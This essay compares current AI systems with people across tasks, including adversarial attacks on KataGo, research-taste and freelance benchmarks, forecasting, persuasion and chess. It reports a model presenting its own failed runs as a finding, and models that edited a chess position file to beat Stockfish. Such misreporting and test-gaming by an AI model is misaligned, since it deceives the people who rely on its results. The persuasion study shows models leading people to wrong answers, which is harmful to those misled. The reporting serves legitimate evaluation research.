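These results make it less clear what "better than people at go" means. Elo ratings assume that players can be put in a single order, but no set of ratings fits all of these results. The adversary's 97% win rate implies a rating about 600 points above KataGo's, but KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

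KataGo is certainly superhuman in the usual sense, which refers to average results against opponents who play normally. If the positions it misjudges arose by chance in one game in 10,000, losing all of those games would lower its win rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. But it could lose nearly every game against an opponent who knows how to create such positions. How much a rare weakness matters therefore depends on whether anyone is looking for it. Average accuracy may be a reasonable standard for a program that reads ordinary medical scans, provided that its rare errors are not much more harmful than its usual ones. It is not a reasonable standard for a program that guards a bank against hackers, because hackers look for weaknesses.

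Tseng and colleagues' standard is that a program should avoid game-losing blunders that a person would not make, and KataGo fails it in positions that amateurs handle easily. The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to the machine, since nobody can copy a grandmaster, freeze the copy and play against it until a weakness appears, and people might do badly in such a test too. But a person who lost this way could change tactics in the next game, whereas KataGo makes the same kind of mistake until someone retrains it.

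The weakness also shows that a much weaker player can sometimes beat a more capable machine, and that people can learn how. But people played against strong go programs for years without finding this method, and Wang and colleagues found it by training a machine against a copy of its target. People defending themselves against a more capable machine would have a much harder task if they had no such copy, or if the machine could learn from its defeats.

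Researchers could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win against the poker program Cepheus, so they had a guarantee about its worst case as well as its average. Go is far too large for that calculation, and negotiation has no fixed rules on which to base one. On those tasks, the only possible evidence that a machine is free of weaknesses that people don't have is that determined attempts to find one have failed.

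## How today's general systems compare with people, task by task

KataGo is a narrow system, as are most programs that clearly outplay people. The leading general systems at the end of 2026 are language models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which can also run programs, search the web and work on a task for hours without help. Such systems have solved mathematical problems that no mathematician had solved, but they still do some office work worse than ordinary employees. The table shows part of their ability profile.

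| Task | Best general system | People | Date of AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in choosing AI experiments | 2.3 | 1 (best expert attempts) | October 2026 |
| Talking quiz-takers into wrong answers | 46% | 35% (paid amateurs) | 2025 |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 0.101 | 0.081 (superforecasters) | October 2025 |
| Judging safety research proposals | 60% | 77% (researchers, estimated) | August 2026 |
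| A research organisation's own work | 82% of requirements | 100% (standard for employees) | November 2026 |
| Winning a hard strategy video game | 20% | 85% (top players, estimated) | October 2026 |
| Running errands with a simple robot | 40% | 95% | October 2025 |
| Completing freelance projects | Under 5% | 100% (freelancers had done them all) | Mid-2026 |

The rows use different units, so averaging them would be meaningless. Current models would probably also do better on the older tests.

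### Choosing and judging research

AI researchers use "research taste" to mean the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the last two of these skills. Each of its eight tasks sets a goal in AI development, such as selecting better training data. A model or a human expert chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, runs the experiments. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

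The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match the best expert attempt on the same task. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, including the chip and the coding agent, compared with $9,123 for an expert attempt.

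Being ahead on average does not mean being ahead on all the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn found that multipliers for individual tasks often differed by factors of ten or more, and they combined them with a geometric mean. Three tasks with multipliers of 0.2, 2 and 30 would give

(0.2 × 2 × 30)^(1/3) ≈ 2.3

although the expert was five times as efficient as the model on the first of them.

The best expert attempt is some way below the best that people could do. About three of the 24 experts tried each of the eight tasks. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of three people is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it. But Jaffe and Sherburn also favoured the experts by comparing the best human attempt with the model's average one. Opus 5.5 therefore outperforms good specialists at this work, but the experiment cannot show that it is superhuman,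 meaning better than the best person.

The experts were better at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of the 540 submissions by models contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions.

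Real research seldom comes with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had not tried this harder version, and they might also have done worse.

Models do much worse than experienced researchers at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers score proposals for AI safety research, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%.

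TASTE has no correct answers apart from people's opinions, so a model with better judgement than the researchers might lose marks for it. A rough calculation suggests that this does not explain the result. If each researcher is right 87% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, two of them agree with probability

0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77

and a perfect judge would agree with them 87% of the time. Better judgement would therefore raise the score unless the researchers share many of the same mistakes. They may share some, since they belong to one small field and half of them could have read the same influential papers.

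Being strong in other areas does not seem to help models much on this task. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank the models. But the low scores make it unlikely that progress in mathematics and programming has carried over to this task to the same extent.

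*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the papers that people later published. Models reached about 26% of the human level at citing the same literature and 18% at arriving at the same ideas. Because this measure could penalise a model for a good idea that nobody else had, the researchers also had experts review proposals blind. The proposals whose ideas matched no human paper received the worst ratings, which suggests that most of those ideas were weak.

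### Whole jobs and long projects

Most benchmarks give a model a well-defined problem, but Epoch AI tested models on the work of its own staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data centre research and planning experiments. It had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would have, and one attempt at each task without human help.

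*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the task requirements on average in October 2026. A person who handed in work of that quality would have to redo it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their answers' length too low, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

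Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, a month later, none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to settle for their first attempt at a research task and preferred their own work to better work by people.

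Epoch's choice of tasks affects this comparison. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop each task once models master it, people will stay ahead on the remaining tasks even as the share of work they do better shrinks.

In programming, *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes by whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides what goes into its code, would accept them. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). People might not score 100% either. Earlier in 2026, Parker Whitfill and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, asked maintainers to review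 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only about two-thirds of them.

Models have done worst on long freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, contains 240 paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took freelancers about 29 hours on average. An agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in late 2025. The rate was still below 5% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*.

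In the first round, nearly half of the projects were of poor quality, more than a third were incomplete, and almost one in five had basic faults such as corrupt files, according to a press account reprinted by The Lowdown Blog (2026). Hausenloy, one of the researchers, blamed many failures on the agents' inability to remember feedback over days and weeks and their poor understanding of how things look.

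A system can be fairly skilled and still have a very low success rate, because one serious fault is enough to spoil a project. If each project has 20 independent requirements, for example, a system could meet 19 of them and still fail because of a serious fault in the last.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 83% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

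On these assumptions, a modest improvement on each requirement could enable agents that fail almost every project today to complete most of them. Work that meets most of the requirements is still worth little to a client who has to find and fix the rest.

AI does better on shorter tasks. In research at MIT, workers rated AI's performance on tasks from their own jobs from 1 to 9. Fortune (2026) reports that by late 2025, models scored at least 7, meaning the work was usable without edits, on about 65% of tasks. Their chance of reaching 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%. These ratings compare AI with a standard rather than with people, and many employees probably also produce superior work less than half the time.

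Such tests measure only part of most jobs. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks and concluded that their tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a profession. An accountant, for example, also has to notice that a client has left something out, decide whom to ask, and remember the answer next year.

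### Learning from practice, and acting in the physical world

People improve at a job by doing it, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can improve only by using notes or earlier attempts that it can still read. Until recently, models improved little this way. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three models, Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Carbon, improved a great deal while playing a board game ten times, which no earlier model had done, and gained almost as much from the practice as people do. Hausenloy's explanation of the freelance failures may already be partly out of date, although a board game gives much clearer feedback than a client who stops sending work.

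Video games test long sequences of decisions. In Slay the Spire, the player builds a deck of cards while fighting through a tower, and early choices can decide the game much later. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, leading models went from struggling to finish the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, while top players win an estimated 85%. The game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data probably included a lot of advice about it. To check whether that explained their success, the researchers also tested the models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the sequel's highest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs, compared with about 95% for top players.

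Most physical tasks fall outside the claim about mental tasks, but planning movements and understanding a room are mental work. In October 2025 the company Andon Labs tested language models that controlled a robot vacuum cleaner in an office. The tasks included finding a package, working out which bag contained butter and waiting until someone had taken it. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people. The robot had no hands, so clumsiness cannot explain the difference. The models often lost track of where they were or moved without checking what was around them.

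### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is unusual in how far machines can exceed people. They think chance limits performance on many important tasks, and that trained people have almost reached that limit. As tests of this view, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading people to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events, especially when the forecasters work in teams with simple software.

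The forecasting prediction still held in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. It scores errors from 0 to 1, half the range of the scale described earlier, so a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025, after adjusting for question difficulty, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. In contests on the website Metaculus, teams of professional forecasters also beat the best AI forecasters in every quarter up to mid-2025, but a system from the company Mantic finished eighth among more than 500 entrants in that summer's Metaculus Cup.

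The institute projected that models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench in about November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A tie would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that machines would not be clearly better. ForecastBench includes many questions about prices, weather and other statistics, on which machines could do well without understanding politics.

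How much a machine could improve on superforecasters depends on how close they already are to the best possible score, which nobody knows. If chance alone accounts for 0.07, a machine could improve on them by at most 0.011, but if it accounts for 0.03, a machine could cut their error by more than half. The superforecasters' large improvement in the second year of Tetlock's project is a reason for caution about where the limit lies, because an estimate near their first-year score would have been wrong.

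The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to the prediction. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers on a quiz. In a live conversation, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person tried to talk each quiz-taker into a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. When the suggested answer was wrong, people chose it about 46% of the time after talking to Claude and 35% after talking to a person, even though choosing it lost them money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is two generations older than the models companies sell now.

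This result does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. The human persuaders wanted the bonus but had no training in persuasion, and participants lost very little by choosing a wrong quiz answer. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised earlier experiments for such low stakes. In some, participants gave up nothing, and in others they gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily. A proper test would compare a model with experienced salespeople or fraudsters, with large sums at stake, but no ethics committee would allow researchers to take people's savings.

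Standard models may also be less persuasive than they could be. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain in 2025 and found that additional training could make a model up to 51% more persuasive on political questions. The methods that increased persuasion most also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. However, these conversations were about opinions, which listeners can change without giving anything up.

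### Chess with and without an engine

Most general language models have played chess rather badly, although they have read millions of games and many books about strategy. They have not absorbed the skill of chess programs, which are far better than any person. Mathieu Acher estimated in 2023 that one version of GPT-3.5 played at a rating of about 1,750, the level of a good club player, although it made an illegal move in about one game in six. Many later chat models were worse. In August 2025, OpenAI's o3 won a tournament among general language models that had to play without chess software. Magnus Carlsen, commenting on the final, put o3 at about 1,200 and its opponent, Grok 4, at about 800.

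General models' weakness at chess comes from how developers train them, not from a limit of the transformer architecture. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to copy the chess engine Stockfish's judgements of positions from ten million games. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, without searching ahead. This is evidence that developers could give a general model the same skill, but the network could only play chess, so the result isn't evidence that general training produces that skill.

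A model that can install Stockfish, a free chess program, and pass on its moves plays as well as Stockfish. Even a model that has to write its own chess program can easily improve on its unaided play. Thomas Ahle's program Sunfish has only a little more than 100 lines of code, but its rating on the website Lichess is around 2,000, about 800 points above Carlsen's estimate of o3's rating.

A model with access to a computer can also avoid playing altogether. In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish and let them enter commands on the computer that ran the game. Some of them changed the file that recorded the position to give themselves a winning one. A test that recorded only the final result would count this cheating as superhuman chess.

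A general system can gain a narrow skill by using a specialised program if a good one exists, the system identifies when to use it, and the rules allow it. The chess engine Stockfish gives only moves and numbers, so it doesn't help a model explain to a beginner why a move was bad. For most tasks on which people are still ahead, such as judging a research proposal or designing a clear chart, nobody has written an equivalent program.

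### A ten-part profile

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to describe a general model's abilities. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide human cognition into ten abilities based on a long-established theory in psychology. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, so a system that matches the adult on all of them scores 100%.

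| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The total depends on how the ten scores are combined. Adding them lets a high mathematics score make up for having no lasting memory, although an employee who forgot each day's work overnight could not do most jobs. If the scores were multiplied instead, as in a geometric mean, GPT-5's total would be zero. In 2025, Fares Fourati proposed an intermediate measure that penalises uneven scores, on which GPT-5 gets about 24%. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

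Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to giving all intelligence a single number applies to all three totals. The individual entries are more informative. GPT-5's zero for storing memories matches Hausenloy's account of the freelance failures, and recent progress on learning from practice suggests that the leading models of late 2026 would score above zero there. The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult. A model that can pass a school mathematics exam and one that can prove an open conjecture both get 10, so the profile shows where machines fall short of people but not how far ahead they are.

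### Whether profiles are evening out

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the average of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 5.7, and their standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 3.1. The scores became slightly more uneven in absolute terms, but their spread fell from 100% to 55% of the average. Neither measure of spread is very meaningful, because scores are capped at 10, which hides any growth in the strongest abilities and will make the scores look even once the weaker abilities catch up.

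The steady rise that Mertens, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in their MIT research is better evidence of broad progress, because it is based on more than 17,000 evaluations by workers, covering over 3,000 tasks. But they studied only tasks that a model can do through text, which leaves out many of the tasks on which machines are weakest.

Leading models also differ from each other. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The three-point gap on software is only roughly two months of progress, since leading models have been gaining about 1.5 points a month on the overall index, based on Jaffe and Sherburn's figures. But the weakness lasted into a later version. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases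 on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra did best overall but was bad at software engineering.

The claim that machines will outperform people on every task depends less on the spread of scores than on whether people are still better at any task. People are currently better at many, including some that do not look hard. Mowshowitz reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

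If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, such exceptions will keep turning up for as long as machines think differently from people, some of them surprisingly close to the machines' strengths. The results on research fit this prediction well. General models outperform good specialists at choosing experiments but can barely tell which of two research proposals the specialists prefer. Both skills are forms of research taste, and someone who knew only human researchers would expect them to go together.

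A simpler explanation than a general difference in how minds work is that developers have so far concentrated on tasks with checkable results. If so, each remaining gap should close once someone finds a way to train for it, and the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 and Slay the Spire suggest this is right. Both explanations are consistent with people finding new exceptions for now, but they predict different long-run results. If exceptions come from missing training, they should become steadily harder to find, until even people paid to look for tasks that an ordinary adult does better find none. If they come from differences in how minds work, people should keep finding them even as average scores rise. So far people have kept finding them, although the exceptions last for a much shorter time than they used to.

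### How soon the scores go out of date

Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret so that the answers don't end up in any model's training data, but this means outsiders cannot check whether the tasks are fair.

Comparing attempts of equal length can understate what machines can do. For the price of one expert attempt in TasteVal, Opus 5.5 could make 32 attempts and submit the one that did best on practice data. This would help on any task where a quick check can identify the best attempt, but much less on tasks such as judging proposals, where choosing well is the hard part.

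Human baselines are becoming harder to obtain. Testing people on a five-minute puzzle is cheap, but a single result on a project that takes a specialist several weeks may cost tens of thousands of dollars. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Comparisons with people are therefore weakest for the longest and most valuable tasks.

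How quickly a result becomes obsolete depends on what it measures. Jaffe and Sherburn found that since December 2025, leading models' efficiency at using experiments had doubled about every three months, or sixteenfold a year. The quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months, or about 1.8-fold a year. A year-old finding that people are more efficient than machines at this kind of work is therefore almost certainly out of date, but a finding that people eventually reach a much better result may still be true.
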